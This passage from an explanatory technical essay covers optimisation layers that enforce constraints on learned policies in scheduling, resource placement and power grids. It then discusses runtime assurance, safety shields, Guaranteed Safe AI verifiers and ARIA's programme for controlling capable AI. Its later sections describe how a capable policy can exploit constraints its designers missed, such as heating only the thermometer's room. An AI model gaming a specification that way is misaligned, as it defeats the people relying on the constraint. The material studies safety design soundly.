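$$d_v=\varepsilon_v+\max(0,\;d_u-s_{uv}).$$

Here $d_u$ is how late the vehicle finishes task $u$, $s_{uv}$ is the spare time before the next task $v$, and $\varepsilon_v$ is any new delay during $v$. Suppose a vehicle finishes task A 20 minutes late. With 5 spare minutes before B and 10 between B and C, it starts B 15 minutes late and C 5 minutes late. If the task before B had finished on time, the vehicle would have started C on time too. The right cost for the connection from B to C therefore depends on what the vehicle did earlier.

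The stochastic version of the problem minimises the cost of the vehicles plus the expected cost of delays. *Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers* (Dalle, Baty and colleagues, 2022) reports that commercial solvers easily find the optimum for up to 25 tasks. For larger problems, a learned model can set a fixed cost for each connection, as in the earlier aircraft example, and the simple solver then finds a schedule that covers every task.

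*Learning structured approximations of combinatorial optimization problems* (Parmentier, 2021) tested this on generated problems with 50 to 5,000 tasks. A linear formula with 23 features set the connection costs. The table compares imitation of an exact solver with a direct search that tried 1,000 sets of weights and kept the one that produced the lowest-cost schedules.

| Training | Gap, 50–100 tasks | Gap, 200–750 tasks | Gap, 1,000–5,000 tasks |
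|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on 50-task problems | 1.67% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
| Direct search on 50-task problems | 4.37% | 3.65% | 3.29% |
| Direct search on problems with 50–1,000 tasks | 0.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

When the methods trained on the same small problems, imitation was clearly better. However, the exact solver could not supply examples with more than 50 tasks. Direct search needs no examples, so it could train on larger problems, which made it the best method overall. Its training took about three hours, and the resulting policy took an average of 0.03 seconds per schedule for the smallest group of problems and 18 seconds for the largest. Since exact solvers can't find the optimum for most of these problems, the gaps are useful mainly for comparing the training methods.

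Smaller problems allow a comparison with the true optimum. In Bouvier, Prunet and colleagues' *Primal-dual algorithm for contextual stochastic combinatorial optimization* (2025), an exact solver found the best schedule for 20 tasks and 25 delay scenarios. The learned policy stayed within 0.5% of the optimal cost, even when heavy noise in training made plain imitation much worse. With little noise, plain imitation also did well.

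Structured reinforcement learning can also train such a policy. In the comparison described earlier, it beat Hoppe and colleagues' simple rule, which minimises vehicle costs and ignores delays.

Training calls the solver many times, which becomes slow as problems grow. *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search* (Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026) shortens each call by freezing part of a schedule and optimising only the rest. With 50 tasks and two thirds of the routes frozen, a solver call took 1.8 milliseconds instead of 4.4, and delay costs were almost as low as after training with the full solver. The method starts from the expert's schedule, so it still needs an expert for the training problems.

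The method was also tested on assigning items to bins with limited capacity. Each step reopened one bin and left the others unchanged, which was orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem. Taking more steps per update brought the results closer to those of training with the full solver.

None of these scheduling tests comes with a guarantee of quality. Parmentier proves such a guarantee for a different problem, which is to connect all points of a network by choosing some links now and the rest once their values are known. With enough training data, the learned method achieves on average at least half the best possible total value. In tests it did far better and matched the results of a heuristic that took about 10,000 times as long.

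### Placing ambulances and bikes

A city can also use a layer to decide where to station resources. In Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar's *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a policy chose every 30 minutes how to distribute 32 ambulances among 25 stations, or 760 bikes among 95 docking stations. The total was fixed, and the constraints could also set a minimum and a maximum for each station and each region, with stations grouped into communities and communities into larger districts.

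The network proposes a share of the resources for each station, so the layer is closer to a projection layer than to one that uses scores. Differentiating an exact projection was at least ten times as slow as the alternatives, so Bhatia and colleagues designed an approximate layer. For limits on single stations, it works as follows:

1. If any proposed number is outside its station's limits, the layer rescales the whole list to fit.
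2. The layer spreads any surplus or shortfall in the total evenly over the stations.
3. It raises any station that is now below its minimum to that minimum, and spreads the remaining difference over the others. It repeats this until every minimum holds.
4. It then does the same for the maximums.

Suppose four stations share ten ambulances and each must have between one and five. The proposal is 5, 4, 3 and 1, which is three too many. Subtracting 0.75 from each gives 4.25, 3.25, 2.25 and 0.25. The last number is below the minimum, so it goes back up to 1. The other three stations must share the remaining nine ambulances, so each loses another 0.25, and the result is 4, 3, 2 and 1.

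With station limits alone, steps 2 to 4 find the exact nearest point. For example, if the total is too high, lowering the numbers can only violate minimums, and any station that reaches its minimum stays there as the others fall further. The approximation therefore comes from the rescaling in step 1. For a proposal of 6, 4, 3 and 1, the layer returns about 4.33, 2.73, 1.93 and 1, while the nearest feasible point is 4.67, 2.67, 1.67 and 1.

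Ambulances come in whole numbers, so the program must still round the result. Rounding each entry of that nearest point separately gives 5, 3, 2 and 1, which would take 11 ambulances. Bhatia and colleagues round to the nearest discrete solution, but their proof of feasibility covers only the numbers before rounding. If the regions are nested and the limits are whole numbers, there is always a feasible way to round, and a program that checks all the limits can find one.

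They compared the approximate layer with two simpler methods. One used an exact projection but left it out of the gradient. The other was a modified softmax, which is fast but works only for some combinations of limits. The softmax fails, for instance, if one station may hold at most 20% of the resources and two others at most 90% each. The table shows average results per simulated episode after five training runs.

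| Test | Earlier method | Projection outside gradient | Modified softmax | Approximate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance calls served in time, regular demand | 342.9 | 342.1 | 339.4 | 341.2 |
| Ambulance calls served in time, with surges | 309.3 | 316.5 | 312.3 | 353.2 |
| Bike customers lost | 175 | 81 | 59 | 69 |

Learning brought no benefit when ambulance demand followed a regular daily pattern. When demand surged unpredictably, ambulances served 14% more calls in time with the approximate layer than with the earlier method, which placed them once and never moved them. The earlier method's one advantage was that it ignored the minimums and maximums. A planner that recalculated the placement every 30 minutes would be a harder comparison.

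For bikes, the modified softmax reduced lost customers by two thirds compared with the earlier method. That method moved bikes with ten trailers that each held five, so part of the reduction may come from the learned policies having more freedom to move bikes. Demand came from slightly modified records of the Hubway bike-sharing system, with 20 weekdays for training and 40 for testing. Both tests ran in simulation.

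### When masking forbidden choices is enough

Some networks build a decision one step at a time without a solver, using a mask to block infeasible choices. This guarantees a feasible decision if every partial decision can still lead to a complete one.

The competition's rules meet that condition. With unlimited vans, a program can always send a separate van to a customer who doesn't fit into any existing route. A mask that checks the van's load and arrival time would therefore never lead to a dead end, though the vans might drive a long way in total. The same is true for a taxi operator who can reject any request that doesn't fit.

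Masking also suffices when the program can detect dead ends in advance with a simple count. If it places ambulances one at a time, it can forbid any placement that would leave too few for the stations still below their minimum. With nested regions, it needs one such count per region. A count is not enough if a taxi operator must serve every request. For example, if driver 1 can reach customers A and B but driver 2 can reach only A, sending driver 1 to A leaves nobody for B. The program can mask out that assignment by running a matching algorithm before each choice, but it then depends on a solver.

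Delivery windows are harder to handle when the number of vans is limited. Suppose a single van leaves the depot at 09:00 and every drive takes an hour. It must reach B and C by 11:00 and A by 12:00. A simple mask allows the van to visit A first, arriving at 10:00. A mask that looks one step ahead also allows this, because it checks B and C separately and the van could still reach either one by 11:00. But the van couldn't reach both by then, so it has to visit A last. Ruling out every such mistake requires the NP-hard look-ahead mentioned earlier.

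Masks don't ensure good decisions either. In 2023, Kool and colleagues wrote that most neural methods for routing still did not outperform the best conventional ones. According to CVRPLib, a benchmark library for vehicle routing, some learned methods have only recently caught up with classic heuristics, but learned methods are among the best when some information is uncertain. For the latter, it cites the winners of the 2022 competition.

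A solver has the advantage of comparing complete decisions. In the earlier example with two vehicles and three requests, vehicle 1 scored highest on request A, at 9. If a program lets vehicle 1 choose first and then masks A, vehicle 2 takes B with a score of 3, for a total of 12. The matching solver reaches 15 by leaving A to vehicle 2. A network that builds the assignment step by step can learn from data to give up A in such cases, whereas the solver calculates the trade-off every time.

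## Does enforcing constraints outside the network make a system safer?

A constrained optimisation layer enforces written conditions, so it makes a system safer only to the extent that someone has expressed the possible harms as constraints. One inequality can capture most of the risk of overloading a grid connection, but nobody knows how to write an inequality that rules out harmful advice from a chatbot.

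### A short list to trust

In the house, only the inequality for the grid connection, a few device limits, the meter readings and the solver must be right. An electrician can read the inequality, compare it with the label on the breaker and lower the limit from 9.2 to 8.7 kW without retraining the network. A few lines of code can also add up the solver's settings and call the fallback policy if the total exceeds the limit, so a bug in the solver need not cause an overload.

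In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues against relying on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to make AI safe. One reason given is that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the available tools. That is also a reason to enforce constraints outside the network, where they hold during training and in unfamiliar situations, whatever the network has learned.

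### Runtime assurance

Engineers used this arrangement before they applied it to neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

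The main controller in this case was a person. The rescue system needed a model only of how the aircraft moves, not of how pilots think, so it would have worked the same way with a neural network in control. Hobbs and colleagues call the general approach runtime assurance. It separates the controller that pursues the task from a simpler mechanism that enforces safety. Engineers don't have to reverify the safety mechanism when they change the main controller, and verifying it gets no harder as that controller grows more complex.

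Aviation rules show why testing alone is not enough to establish that a controller is safe. A failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a controller would need roughly three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying.

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which switches between a main controller and a verified backup. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. With $\hat u$ for the main controller's proposal and $u_b$ for the backup's action, it is

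$$u=\begin{cases}\hat u & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set}\\ u_b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Hobbs and colleagues contrast Simplex filters, which reject a proposal and switch to a backup action, with filters that change the proposal as little as possible, as a projection layer does. In the house, if the controller proposes 7.4 kW for the car and 4.0 kW for the battery, a Simplex filter might reject both and switch the charger off, whereas projection returns 5.3 and 1.9 kW. Correcting the proposal preserves more of the plan, but rejecting it is easier to test because engineers can try out the backup action in advance. Rejection also works when an action can't be reduced slightly.

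### Rejecting actions on a power grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter of this kind on simulated grids. A policy could do nothing or disconnect one line, which changes how power flows through the rest of the grid. Before each action, a shield simulated the next step and blocked the action if any line's predicted load exceeded 98% of its limit.

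The paper describes the shield's next step in two ways. In the main text, the shield looks for the safe action with the fewest changes from the proposal. In the appendix, it does nothing. The two versions often agree. If the policy proposes to disconnect line 3, doing nothing is one change away, while disconnecting line 7 instead is two changes away, so the nearest safe action is to do nothing whenever that is safe. The versions differ when doing nothing would cause an overload, which is most likely after a line has failed.

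Malik tested that situation on a 14-node grid by disabling a line at the start of each episode, which lasted up to 200 steps. A peak load above 1 means at least one line exceeded its limit. The two-level policy chooses among broader goals for the grid's layout instead of individual actions.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
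| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, although Malik describes safety as an invariant that holds regardless of the policy's quality. An action that passes a one-step check can still lead to an unavoidable overload later, and rejecting an action does not help if its replacement also overloads a line. Under normal conditions, a random policy with the shield survived only 102 steps, compared with 164 for the trained policy without it. A filter can therefore protect the system regardless of the policy only if it also keeps the system in states where a safe action remains available.

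On a larger grid, all the controllers survived to the end. The shield lowered the two-level policy's peak load from 0.98 to 0.87, but this was barely better than the 0.88 of the simplest controller, the ordinary policy with no shield.

These tests don't directly compare rejection with correction. The drone test by Yun and colleagues comes closer to doing so. In that test, the layer that adjusted the actions stayed nearer to the path than the method that switched to a backup policy.

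### Proposals for AI with quantitative guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar separation for much more capable AI systems. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

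On a small scale, the formula for the house's grid power is the world model, the 9.2 kW limit is the specification, and the code that checks the total is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but the basic grid constraint covers only a single moment.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for possible errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a proven property holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a layer that runs every five seconds with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this lower bound is 98% for a day but only 0.2% for a year. The true probability may be far higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and keeping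 a trustworthy backup, because switching off a controller can be unsafe, as it would be in a moving car.

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since 2024, in a programme with a budget of £59 million that Dalrymple first directed. In April 2025, University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would develop quantitative safety guarantees for applications. The programme has since changed course twice:

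- In November 2025 it cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway.
- It later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Existing projects will run to completion, but the focus is now on cybersecurity, with eight new projects that share £22 million.

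Ammann also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

Cybersecurity also has a precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with system size, but Ammann expects AI to reduce it. The plan still lists energy grids and supply chains as later applications, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup would together carry a certificate. None of the reasons for the change is a failed attempt to control a physical system, but the current programme ends in 2027, so it may produce little field evidence about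 such systems.

### Harm inside the feasible set

A decision can satisfy every constraint and still do damage. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters for vehicles check that the vehicle avoids collisions and stays on the road. A series of commands can pass these checks and still use up the energy or time the vehicle needs to complete its route.

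A missing constraint can be added only after someone notices that it is missing, and noticing is more urgent when the policy is capable. Suppose a building's comfort constraint depends on a single thermometer in the hall. A mediocre heating policy warms all the rooms about equally, so the thermometer is a good proxy for comfort. A policy that has learned to save as much energy as possible may heat the hall and let the bedrooms go cold.

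Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at optimising. A constraint layer blocks the violations its designers thought of, but the reward pushes the policy towards the ones they missed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a partial answer. The verifier can check whether a trusted backup could still rescue the system, as the drone's layer does, instead of trying to define every kind of harm. This helps with harms that develop slowly, as long as the designer can describe the states to avoid, but it would not have helped with the cold bedrooms.

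### Working at the edge

The cheapest feasible decision often lies exactly at a limit, where a small error in the constraint matters most, so a policy trained to minimise cost operates there much of the time. Suppose the difference between the house's written limit and its true limit is unknown, but normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 kW. A policy that runs at the written limit then has a 50% chance of exceeding the true one. The chance falls to 16% at 0.2 kW below the written limit and to 2.3% at 0.4 kW below.

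These chances don't average out over time, because the error is the same every night. If the limit is too high, a good policy overloads the connection whenever electricity is cheap. With a more cautious policy, like the decision tree in the Belgian trial, the mistake rarely shows.

The usual remedy is a safety margin, and in this example 0.4 kW would remove most of the risk. The policy will then run at the new limit, so the margin has to cover the whole error. Seeing that a cautious early version of the policy rarely comes near the limit doesn't show that the margin is large enough.

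### When the layer hides a poor policy

A system whose layer corrects every second decision can look as reliable from the outside as one whose layer never acts. Replies to this objection rely on the log of corrections. On Malik's grid, the shield vetoed about 15% of the ordinary policy's actions after a line failure, but only one in 800 of the two-level policy's. An operator who sees the first figure knows that the policy is unfit for such events, even if the grid has stayed up so far. A network with penalties alone gives no comparable warning. A low correction count is weaker evidence that a policy is fit, because a policy can avoid corrections by doing very little.

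The more serious danger is that people accept a worse policy because a layer stands behind it. Consider three systems, and suppose for simplicity that the policy and the layer fail independently:

| System | Unsafe proposals | Layer failures | Unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully tested policy, no layer | 1 in 100,000 | – | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hastily trained policy with layer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
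| Carefully tested policy with layer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The layer makes either policy safer. But an operator who adds it and skips the testing gets ten times as many unsafe decisions as one who tests carefully without the layer. Real failures are also not independent, since a faulty meter can give wrong data to both the network and the layer. Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, but warn that it doesn't replace confidence in the main controller.

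Words such as "guaranteed" can lead readers to confuse meeting a formal specification with being safe in practice. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would reach the ground intact. Su and colleagues similarly warn that constraints for electricity grids may hold in theory but fail in use, and almost all tests there have been run in simulation.

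*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a guarantee applies to a model, but argues that the model only has to be correct, not exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, but here they are at least written down for others to challenge. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. For a grid connection, moving the problem helps because checking one inequality and a meter is far easier than checking a neural network, though the benefit shrinks as the model grows.

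### Enforcing a value judgement exactly

Some constraints express a judgement about what is right rather than describe a physical limit. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, built a projection layer for these. It takes a batch of predictions about people or businesses and returns the closest batch that treats specified groups equally on average.

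In one test, a network predicted the hourly wages of 1,200 employees to help a company find people who earn much less than predicted and might deserve a raise. For each of ten groups, such as women, men or employees aged 50 and over, the average prediction had to match the average actual wage almost exactly. The layer met all ten constraints. Networks trained with a penalty did so only at the highest penalty weight tried, with an error about 12% larger. Projecting the predictions only after training also met the constraints, but it lowered the predicted wages of 319 employees by up to 5%, which makes the company less likely to notice if they are underpaid.

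A constraint can defeat the tool's purpose even when the solver enforces it perfectly. Suppose a company pays men €20 an hour and women €18 for the same work, and has equal numbers of each. A network given only the work as input predicts €19 for everyone, so every woman earns less than predicted. The layer then shifts the predictions until each group's average matches its actual pay, €20 for men and €18 for women. The discrepancy that showed the discrimination disappears, so the tool no longer flags anyone.

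A different definition of fairness would not settle the matter, because the definitions can contradict each other. Write $\bar p$ for a group's average prediction and $\bar y$ for its average true outcome. One definition requires equal average predictions for groups A and B, and another requires equal average errors:

$$\bar p_A=\bar p_B,\qquad \bar p_A-\bar y_A=\bar p_B-\bar y_B.$$

Together, the two definitions imply $\bar y_A=\bar y_B$. If 20% of rural businesses and 10% of urban ones default on their loans, no predictions can satisfy both definitions. With equally large groups and accurate initial predictions, a layer that enforces the first definition moves both averages to 15%, which understates the risk for rural businesses and overstates it for urban ones. People have to decide whether this is a fair way to share the burden, and Troxell and colleagues warn that a bad choice of constraint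 can create new disparities.

The guarantee is also weaker when predictions arrive a few at a time, because a small batch may contain hardly anyone from one of the groups. In that case, Troxell and colleagues let individual batches break the constraint and guarantee only that the average gap stays within the tolerance in the long run, which doesn't protect people in the batches that break it.

### When nobody can write the constraints

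According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers routinely write safety specifications for controllers, for example to keep a robot from colliding with things. Such specifications become harder to write as a system's tasks become more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach but describes it as unpromising for chatbots. It recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

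Designers can sometimes state a safety rule for a whole system even when they can't specify what one of its components should do, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety at that level. For example, nobody can write down what makes an image show a pedestrian, but it is easy to state that a car must keep its distance from people. Applying that rule still requires the positions of the people around the car, and if a neural network supplies them, that network must be trusted too.

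Another option is a cautious rule that also forbids many harmless actions. One proposal would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests testing only whether a virus could enter human cells at all. According to the post, this narrower test would also block some useful gene therapies, and even it is beyond current capabilities.

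A network could also learn the constraints from examples of human judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such data usually fit many different sets of preferences, and that people generally can't interpret the result. The solver would then enforce the output of a second network exactly, including its mistakes, and an electrician would no longer have a short list to check. Ammann's programme instead funds tools that help people state requirements they have never put into words, and that look for cases where a draft rule gives a result nobody wanted.
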